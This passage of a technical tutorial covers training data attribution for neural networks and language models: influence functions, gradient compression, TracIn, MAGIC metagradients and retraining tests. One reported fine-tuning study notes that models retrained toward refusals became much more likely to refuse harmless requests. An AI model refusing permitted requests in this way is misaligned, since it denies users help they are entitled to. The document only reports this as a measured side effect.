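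The second remedy is to process many queries together, so that they share each training gradient. The difficulty is keeping all the vectors v in memory. Grosse and colleagues compressed each layer's part of v into a matrix of rank 32, which had a negligible effect on the scores and left room for hundreds of queries. Tracing all twenty words of a sentence also involves many queries. Before compression, the gradient of a loss has a rank no higher than the number of tokens. For a saliency score the limit is twice that, because each token contributes two terms to the second derivative. It would therefore be sensible to recheck the compression before relying on it for saliency scores.

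### Storing compressed gradients

If many people will ask about the same model, we can compute the training gradients once and store them. We have to compress them first, because the full gradient for one training example takes up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

TRAK compresses each gradient to r numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix with r rows. Dot products between the compressed gradients approximate the original ones, but the multiplication takes on the order of rp operations, more than computing the gradient. Zhang and Amiri instead keep only r randomly chosen entries of the gradient. This found wrong labels about as well as a random matrix or principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions in which the gradients vary most. All three methods scored between 0.82 and 0.85 with the larger of two sizes of fine-tuned add-on.

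Dropping entries is riskier for an explanation that depends on few parameters. In the four-point example, if we keep only the entry for θ₂, A appears to have no influence on the first word. We could miss a training example's influence on a measurement of a single attention head in the same way.

In September 2026, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, reduced each stored number to a single bit. Their method, EOGP, has four steps:

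1. Multiply each training gradient by H^(−1/2), using EK-FAC. Applying the same factor to ∇φ later turns the influence into a plain dot product, apart from the sign.
2. Keep the components along the EK-FAC directions with the greatest curvature.
3. Use PCA to select a smaller number of directions among these.
4. For each layer, store only the sign of each remaining component, and one number for their average size.

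For example, the components (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) become the signs (+, −, +) and a single size, 0.3. This is crude, but the same storage holds sixteen times as many components as it would in the usual 16-bit format. The vector for ∇φ stays at full precision.

A GPT-2 gradient takes up 162 megabytes. EOGP had a higher LDS with 96 kilobytes per training example than any other compression method tested had with up to 1,536 kilobytes. With 384 kilobytes, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction.

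For a model with 32 billion parameters, the method cuts each gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to 115.6 kilobytes, but it also needs 481 gigabytes of PCA matrices shared by all examples. These matrices take up more space than the compressed gradients until the store holds about 4.2 million examples, so the method makes most sense for very large training sets. Retraining models of this size was impractical, so Heo and colleagues checked only that the rankings resembled EK-FAC's. On GPT-2, methods that agreed more closely with EK-FAC also tended to have a higher LDS, so the comparison is a reasonable substitute for retraining but not a test of the 32-billion-parameter results.

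A compressed store can be used to measure influence on any differentiable φ, including one chosen after the store was built. Tests so far have used only losses as φ. The store also leaves out the word vectors, which can matter for a saliency score.

### TracIn

TracIn drops the Hessian and follows the training run instead. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single training step. If the model takes a step of size η on example z, its parameters change by −η∇L(z, θ), so a measurement φ changes by about −η∇φ(θ)·∇L(z, θ). Adding this up over every step that used z gives z's total contribution. Because nobody saves the parameters after every step, the practical version uses k saved checkpoints:

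TracIn(z) = −Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇φ(θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ)

(The original formula has no minus sign because it measures how much z reduces a test loss.) This takes k gradients for φ and k gradients for each training example. It is the differentiable counterpart of rerunning the explanation after every training step, which the previous section described.

The approximation for a single step is good, with a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss on a small network for MNIST. Using only a few checkpoints loses more accuracy, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns. Garima and colleagues got better results from checkpoints where the loss was falling quickly than from evenly spaced ones, since gradients become small late in training. Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that checkpoints have one advantage over the full record of training, which is that two identical training examples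 always get the same score. The full version gives them different scores if they were used at different times in training.

To test TracIn, Garima and colleagues mislabeled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked all the images by each one's influence on its own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. But this experiment covers only self-influence. In the earlier comparison with retrained models, TracIn's LDS for effects on test examples was close to zero.

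Like the credits in the previous section, TracIn scores don't measure the effect of removing an example. In the four-point example, A's score keeps growing by about 0.02 per pass even after the model has converged, because the formula counts every change that a step on A makes to θ₁ but doesn't account for the later steps on B that undo it.

*Traceprop* (2026) avoids the second pass over the data by compressing and logging the gradients while the model trains. This only works if it is set up before training starts.

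### Differentiating through the training run

We can account for the later steps by differentiating through all of them. This gives a metagradient, a derivative taken through the whole training run, from the final model back to the weights of the training examples. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses it to calculate influence without approximating the Hessian or assuming that training reached a minimum.

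They fix the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so that the final model depends only on the weights. With plain gradient descent, each step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η Σᵢ wᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θₜ)

where the sum runs over the examples in the current batch and each wᵢ is normally one divided by the batch size. After training, the method works backwards:

1. Set Δ = ∇φ at the final parameters.
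2. Go back one step. For each example in that step's batch, add −η∇L(zᵢ, θₜ)·Δ to its score.
3. Replace Δ with Δ − ηHₜΔ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of that batch's loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the start of training.

Step 2 is the TracIn formula with Δ in place of ∇φ(θₜ). The method differs from TracIn because step 3 updates Δ to include how later training amplifies or undoes a change made at step t. If the model has converged, the sum of the vectors Δ, each multiplied by η, approaches H⁻¹∇φ, and the metagradient becomes the ordinary influence function.

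Suppose we train the four-point model from zero with η = 0.1, using all four examples at every step, and trace θ₁:

| Training steps | θ₁ | Metagradient for A | Metagradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 1.10 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

After 200 steps, the metagradients match the influence function. After 20 steps, θ₁ is still below B's target of 0.9, so B has raised it. The metagradient predicts that training without B would lower θ₁ by 0.14, and the true decrease is 0.19. People often stop training a neural network before it converges, so a method that describes the model they have at that point is valuable.

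Working backwards requires the parameters at every training step. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose demonstrations for training robots, notes that the obvious approach would be to save the model after each step. For BERT with an optimiser that keeps two extra numbers per parameter, a run of 1,024 steps would fill about 1.4 terabytes. MAGIC instead uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves only about log T states for a run of T steps and recomputes the others as needed. In practice, one measurement takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

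MAGIC's estimates are far more accurate than earlier ones. To test them, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained the models. For an image network on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly. The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat, because the retrained models kept the same random seed, while the earlier methods are designed to predict an average over seeds. But someone who asks why a particular model relied on a particular word is usually asking about that model, not an average over seeds.

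### Smooth training and a smooth measurement

MAGIC works only if both the training run and the measurement are smooth. A discrete φ, such as "the first word ranks first", still needs a smooth substitute. Without one, Δ would start at zero and stay there, so every training example would score zero.

The training run is smooth if changing the examples' weights slightly changes the metagradient only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training recipes fail this condition, but that one can often find a similar recipe that meets it. A simpler fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores leave out the data from those steps.

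MAGIC is harder to use on long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (November 2026) tried it on the full training run of a language model learning arithmetic. The size of Δ grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards, which makes it 54 to 147 times larger over 1,000 steps. In one run, a quarter of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of Δ prevented this, but the LDS was then only 0.217 and 0.168 with two random seeds, too low to distinguish from chance with the 12 subsets tested. No setting in the search produced both a model that learned arithmetic and stable scores for the full run. MAGIC's near-perfect results therefore apply to fairly short training runs, which include much fine-tuning but not the pretraining of a large model.

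### Sharing metagradients between measurements

Tracing all 20 words of a sentence with MAGIC takes 20 replays, or 60 to 100 times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a way to share fewer replays across many measurements.

Differentiation is linear, so starting a replay with a weighted sum of several gradients ∇φ gives the same weighted sum of their influence scores. If we need only that sum, as with the gap between two words, one replay gives the exact metagradient. To estimate the separate scores of k measurements from B < k replays, the method approximates each measurement's list of scores with the closest combination of the B lists from the replays. Finding that combination takes one additional forward-mode pass through training per replay.

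The choice of weighted sums depends on the goal. One version, MAGE, tries to minimise the total error in the scores, so it concentrates on the measurements with the largest influences. The other, SPELL, gives every measurement equal importance, which leads to a higher LDS. These are the results for 500 test losses after removing 1% of the training data:

| Method | Replays | LDS on CIFAR-10 | LDS on TinyStories |
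|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With a fifth of the replays, SPELL keeps about half of MAGIC's LDS. That is a large drop, and if only a few scores matter, it would be better to use the replays on those scores. The scores in one explanation may be easier to compress than 500 unrelated losses, since neighbouring pixels in a heat map probably depend on similar training data, but Chen and colleagues tested only losses.

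### Choosing a method

The table gives the computation needed to trace one score. The accuracy figures come from different models and datasets, so they show only roughly what each method can do and can't be used to rank the methods. Every method here except retraining needs a differentiable φ. When φ isn't differentiable, the covariance and checkpoint-difference methods in the previous section take less computation than retraining.

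| Method | What it stores | Cost per explanation | Differentiable φ? | Latest reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | One model at a time | n training runs | No | The reference for the other methods |
| Conjugate gradients | A few vectors the size of the model | One pass over the data per iteration, plus n gradients | Yes | Close to retraining for logistic regression on MNIST |
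| Stochastic recursion (LiSSA) | A few vectors the size of the model | Often thousands of Hessian-vector products, plus n gradients | Yes | Close to retraining on MNIST, but worse than no Hessian on RoBERTa |
| EK-FAC | Three or more times the layers' weights | About one backward pass, plus n gradients | Yes | 0.612 on a small language model; LDS of 0.221 on Pythia-14M |
| One-bit projection (EOGP) | 96–384 KB per example for GPT-2, plus shared matrices | One gradient and n short dot products | Yes | Higher LDS at 96 KB than other compression methods at 1,536 KB |
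| TracIn | k checkpoints | k(n + 1) gradients | Yes | LDS of 0.020 on CIFAR-10 |
| MAGIC | About log T training states | 3–5 training runs | Yes, and smooth training | LDS of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on TinyStories; about 0.2 on a long run |
| SPELL, 100 replays for 500 scores | As MAGIC, plus 100 lists of scores | A fifth of a replay and of a forward-mode pass | Yes, and smooth training | LDS of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on TinyStories |

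## Checking the result by retraining

Most of the methods described so far estimate how an explanation would change if the training data changed. Both the estimate and the stand-in for the explanation can be wrong, even when the influence scores look plausible. We can check the scores by changing the training data, training new models and running the original explanation on those models.

### A retraining test

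Suppose an influence calculation has picked out the training reviews that made "loved" the most salient word in the test review. These steps test that result:

1. Write down the test input, the explanation and the measurement φ in advance. For a top-ranked word, record both the word and the gap between its score and the next highest.
2. Train several models on all the data, each with a different random seed, and run the explanation on each model.
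3. Choose four equally large sets of training examples: the highest-scoring, the most negative, a random set, and a set of look-alikes. The look-alikes should match the highest-scoring examples in label, length and wording, but have scores near zero.
4. Remove one set at a time and retrain with the same seeds and the same number of training steps.
5. Run the explanation on every new model and compare it with the results from step 2.
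6. Repeat the test with each set duplicated instead of removed. The effects should reverse.

The look-alikes serve as a comparison because removing any reviews that contain "loved" might make the word less salient, and a keyword search could find such reviews. If removing the look-alikes has as much effect as removing the highest-scoring reviews, the influence calculation did no better than a keyword search.

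The test removes sets because a single example usually has too small an effect to measure. But large sets cause a different problem because, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, adding up individual influence estimates tends to underestimate the effect of removing a whole group. Trying several sizes, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the data, is sensible, as is checking the model's accuracy each time. If accuracy collapses, the explanation will probably change no matter which examples we removed.

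### What to report

Four results are worth reporting:

- **Sign:** how often the predicted and actual changes in φ have the same direction.
- **Size:** the actual change divided by the predicted change.
- **Rank correlation:** the LDS over random subsets, with the explanation's score as φ.
- **Flip rate:** how often the discrete explanation changed, alongside how often it differs between two models trained on the same full dataset.

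The size of the estimates needs a separate check because the LDS does not measure scale, and estimates that are too small can fail to show a change in the top word.

### Why one retrained model is a poor reference

Training with different random seeds gives different models, so removing an example changes the distribution of models that training can produce. To see how this affects the test, suppose that training randomness adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the gap in the four-point example:

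| Training data | Average gap | Runs with the first word on top |
|---|---|---|
| All four examples | 0.05 | 69% |
| Without A | −0.15 | 7% |
| Without B | 0.25 | 99% |
| Without C or without D | 0.05 | 69% |

When two models are trained on all four examples, their top words differ 43% of the time. So if we trained one model with C and one without it, there would be a 43% chance that their top words differed, even though C has no effect on the top word.

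With K runs on each side, the standard error of the difference in average gaps is 0.1 × √(2/K). Ten runs on each side are plenty for A, whose removal lowers the gap by 0.20. If removing an example changed the gap by only 0.01, we would need 800 runs on each side to reduce the standard error to half the effect.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) predicted how removing single training examples would affect a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They made these predictions by differentiating through training, then compared them with retrained models. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs, but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the agreement didn't depend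 on matching the runs.

We can't replace these seeds with samples of nearby models, which the covariance method of Kreer and colleagues uses, because those samples all stay close to one trained model.

Removing an example can also change how much models vary without changing their average. In the four-point example, if the noise in the gap rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and the average gap stayed the same, the first word would be on top in 54% of runs instead of 69%. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found training images of handwritten digits that affected the variance of an output much more than its mean. When they ranked random subsets of the training data by effect on the mean and by effect on the variance, the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only 8% on the concrete data and 11% on the digits.

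### Influence functions without convexity

The usual derivation of the influence function assumes a single best set of parameters, which a neural network doesn't have. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead ask how to turn models trained on all the data into approximate samples of models trained without z. Their answer is to move each model by its own influence estimate:

θ₋z ≈ θ + (1/n) H⁺ ∇L(z, θ)

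H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts the curvature where it isn't zero and ignores flat directions. The parameter shift is the same as in the earlier method of rerunning an explanation at estimated parameters, but here we apply it to several models trained with different seeds. We run the explanation on each model before and after the shift to get a predicted flip rate.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify the shift in part by proving that the derivative through a training run approaches the influence function plus a component in the flat directions. This requires that the learning rate shrink suitably, that training approach a local minimum quickly enough, and that the loss on z have no slope in the flat directions at that minimum. If training ends at a saddle point instead, the derivative is likely to grow without limit.

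They also consider models drawn from a distribution in which a model's probability falls exponentially as its loss rises. As this distribution concentrates on the lowest losses, the influence function becomes the best small shift from the original distribution to the distribution without z, apart from higher-order errors. Ordinary training resembles this sampling but is not identical to it.

These results justify using influence functions for networks with many minima if training runs for long enough, but they don't guarantee accuracy for a network whose training stopped early. In an experiment on the concrete data, the influence function's predictions reached a correlation of about 90% with the derivative through training, but only late in the run.

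Flat directions may matter much more for explanations than for predictions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the outputs they measured barely depended on these directions. In their earlier work on fooling explanations, Heo, Joo and Moon substantially changed a network's heat maps while barely reducing its accuracy, so a heat map can change along directions that hardly affect the training loss. Before relying on the formula for a heat map, one could measure how much of ∇φ lies in nearly flat directions.

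### Evidence that influence functions are fragile

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) contains some of the best-known evidence against influence functions. Basu and colleagues began with networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian, trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers. They removed influential flowers one at a time, continued training from the original parameters, and compared the predicted and actual changes in the loss on one test flower.

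The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. The estimates were often wrong for larger image networks, and their accuracy depended on the chosen test example. On ImageNet, a very large image dataset, even leave-one-out retraining gave noisy results.

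Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They suggest that the earlier result came from a lack of statistical testing. This criticism is fair, but their own experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 don't support using influence functions for larger networks. The correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST.

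Epifano and colleagues also question the retraining procedure. When they continued training the MNIST network without an example, its test loss jumped sharply, which suggests that the parameters had left the original minimum. An influence function only predicts how that minimum moves, so it can't predict such a jump. They also show that a rank correlation can be high even when the estimates are poor. It was 0.85 for both an Iris network and an MNIST network, although only the Iris estimates matched the true changes well.

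### What influence functions approximate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question. They divide the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap:** an influence function describes a model that continues from its trained parameters, while retraining starts from scratch.
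- **Proximity gap:** the damping term λ keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- **Non-convergence gap:** if training stopped early, further training changes the model even when no example is missing.
- **Linearisation error:** the influence function replaces a curved path with a straight one.
- **Solver error:** the inverse-Hessian-vector product is only approximate.

The non-convergence gap can even reverse the apparent effect of removing an example. When we stopped training the four-point model after 20 steps, θ₁ was 0.71. If we continue training until the model converges, θ₁ reaches 1.10 with A and 0.90 without it, so removing A lowers θ₁ by 0.20. Comparing 0.90 with the earlier 0.71 would wrongly suggest that removing A raises θ₁.

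To leave out the first three gaps, Bae and colleagues define the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the parameters at the end of training, even if training stopped early. Dᵢ measures how far the model's output on example i has moved from its original value, and for the squared error used here it is half the squared difference. The formula therefore makes the model fit z worse while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. For the fully trained four-point model with λ = 0, removing A in this way gives θ₁ = 0.90, the same as retraining.

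For neural networks, the two can be very different. Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. They then calculated the rank correlation between the influence function's predicted changes in test loss and three references:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
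| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

In their experiments on images, text and tabular data, the first three gaps contributed more than the linearisation and solver errors. Removing more examples sharply increased the linearisation error. More damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap.

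Grosse and colleagues use the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) to interpret influence functions for large language models. The PBRF may be good enough for finding mislabeled examples, but someone who plans to delete data and train a new model needs to know what retraining will do, and they can't learn that from good agreement with the PBRF.

It is also unclear how much of the disagreement with retraining is noise. Bae and colleagues compared single runs, and the results on the concrete data show that correlations from single runs can be near zero even when the average predictions are good. Averaging over hundreds of seeds would help show how much is noise, but for single removals, Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried this only on a small network.

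### Training the final model further

Someone who downloads a model often can't repeat its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose training the final model a little longer, both with and without an example, and averaging the difference over random seeds:

effect of removing z = average of [φ(further training without z) − φ(further training on all the data)]

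Subtracting the second term removes the effect of further training, which would otherwise be misleading in the 20-step example. The result measures how sensitive the existing model is to z, but not how much z contributed during the original training. Wei and colleagues allow φ to be any evaluation of the model, so φ could be an explanation, although they tested only the loss on test examples.

They consider this measure more natural than the PBRF, whose unusual objective they describe as tailored to influence functions. They used this measure to test eight attribution methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 images and film-review sentences from SST-2, averaging over 100 seeds.

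First-order methods, which multiply gradients and ignore the Hessian, initially agreed best with the results of further training, but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were steadier, probably because they account for curvature, but they never agreed as closely as the first-order methods did at their best. This is surprising because influence functions usually do better in comparisons with full retraining.

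All the methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 and on SST-2, where the model was BERT. The SST-2 result is discouraging for text explanations, since Meng and colleagues also applied BERT to film reviews. Averaging over seeds improved the agreement, and 10 to 20 seeds gave most of the improvement that 100 did. Further training can therefore be a reasonable first check for a small set of examples.

### Removing the evidence and trying to find it

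Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions can find the training text from which a language model learned something. Their design has three steps:

1. Separate the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or fact from the rest of the training text.
2. Train one model on all the text and another without those sentences, then keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
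3. Check how many of the ten most influential training sentences for each question contain the pattern or fact.

The second step matters because models can learn a pattern from indirect evidence. With 5.6 billion tokens of training text, removing sentences with words such as "anymore" in their usual negative contexts lowered accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, close to chance. But removing the sentences that supported facts lowered accuracy on those facts by less than four percentage points.

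To focus on grammar, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each training sentence's influence on an incorrect test sentence from its influence on the correct one. For test sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten training sentences contained the same pattern, using the best influence method for each pattern. The share was only 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts.

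BM25, a keyword search, found the reflexives perfectly. It did as well as the best influence method on one other grammatical pattern, but worse on the remaining two and on facts. A retraining test without look-alikes could therefore credit influence functions with something a keyword search does better.

Some of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "himself" should refer to a boy. The experiment shows whether the influential sentences contain the right kind of evidence. It doesn't measure the effect of those sentences, because Sindlinger and colleagues didn't remove them and retrain. They also used only one seed per model.

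### When exact scores stop matching retraining

MAGIC's scores failed for full training runs in the *MathaMAGICal* arithmetic experiments (see the previous section), but they were much better for short parts of a run. With a 152-million-parameter model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 in four separate windows of 100 training steps. Multiplying gradients at a single checkpoint gave scores near zero.

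These good results depended on the training recipe. For a model with 86 million parameters, the LDS was 0.90–0.99 in windows with 512 rows of text per step, but −0.08 in a 400-step window and 0.08 with 64 rows per step. Because the amount of data was fixed, longer windows also had smaller batches, so the experiment can't show whether window length or batch size caused the low scores.

The rankings of individual blocks of training text also applied only to one run. When the researchers changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between the rankings of the same blocks was at most 0.09. A score can therefore be correct for one model but fail to predict what another run will learn. To explain one model, we should keep its seed fixed when we retrain. To make a claim about what models usually learn from the data, we need to average both the predictions and the results over seeds.

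Results for whole types of training data were more stable. Across runs, worked examples and single arithmetic facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. In a separate test with three seeds, removing all the worked examples reduced correct answers to 0 out of 200, compared with 148 after removing random blocks. But the worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn the format.

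The loss and the number of correct answers often changed by very different amounts. In some short windows for the smaller model, the attribution scores predicted changes in loss well (LDS 0.61–0.93), but the number of correct answers hardly changed. Similarly, a top-ranked word's score could change while the word stays the same, so we need to recompute both.

### Reweighting and rewriting examples

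Influence functions predict the effect of giving a training example more or less weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reweighting an example with changing its content. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to find the examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer an unanswerable question.

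The researchers selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples from 64,000 fine-tuning examples. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their answers with refusals. They did the same to random examples, and kept the data in the same order in every run.

Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Larger weights and larger sets didn't help. Rewriting the answers had a much clearer effect. The table shows how often each model declined to answer unanswerable questions:

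| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The contrast was similar for harmful requests. On one test, doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples changed OLMo2-7B's safety score from 0.792 to 0.779, while rewriting them as refusals raised it to 0.880. Rewriting random examples gave 0.795. The model also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

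Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find examples worth rewriting even when reweighting them has little effect. This seems right, but it doesn't confirm the influence estimates, because rewriting an example's answer changes its gradient. In the four-point example, C has no influence because the model already fits its target of 1.05, but changing that target to 0.25 would lower θ₂ from 1.05 to 0.65. The selected questions may be useful for teaching refusal simply because they resemble the test questions. Luo and colleagues compared several other selection methods, but not a keyword search.

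The same problem affects Meng and colleagues' experiments, which altered influential training sentences instead of removing them. To test the scores, we have to remove or repeat the original sentences.

Removing examples did have clear effects in the earlier experiments on grammar and attention heads. Those experiments used small models trained from scratch, while Luo and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, which may have already learned much of the same behaviour.

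### Signs of failure

Some problems are visible before retraining. If the same few examples top the list for unrelated explanations, their gradients are probably unusually large. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length to prevent this, but the scaling gave more weight to short texts. For their Wikipedia model, 22% of the most influential sentences for facts were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

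Damping can also change which examples rank highest. Suppose one example acts along a direction with a curvature of 0.5 and has a score of 0.2/(0.5 + λ), while another acts along a much flatter direction, with a curvature of 0.01, and has a score of 0.01/(0.01 + λ). With λ = 0.001, the scores are 0.40 and 0.91. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.33 and 0.09, so the order reverses. In tests by Wei and colleagues, scores computed with λ = 0.01 agreed better with the results of further training than scores computed with 0.001, the value Bae and colleagues had used, but the best value will depend on the model.

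| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The same outliers top every list | Very large gradients | Scale the gradients, then check for very short texts |
| The ranking changes with λ | The scores depend on nearly flat directions | Compare several values of λ, and choose one using separate retraining tests |
| The explanation differs between seeds before any data are removed | The data don't determine the explanation | Report how often each explanation occurs, or limit the claim to one model and fix its seed |
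| The stand-in changes after retraining but the explanation doesn't | The explanation is far from a tie, or the stand-in is a poor match | Check the distance to the tie, then try another stand-in |
| Random removal has as much effect | Too much noise, or too many examples removed | Use more seeds and smaller sets |
| Look-alikes have as much effect | The scores mainly reflect shared words or topics | Use the simpler search |
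| Removing and repeating the examples move φ in the same direction | Noise, or changes too large for a linear estimate | Use more seeds and smaller changes |
| The order is right but the sizes are wrong | High leverage, damping or a poor Hessian approximation | Correct the scale using some retrained models before predicting flips |
| Metagradients grow very large | The training run is too long or unstable | Trace a shorter part of the run and test it separately |
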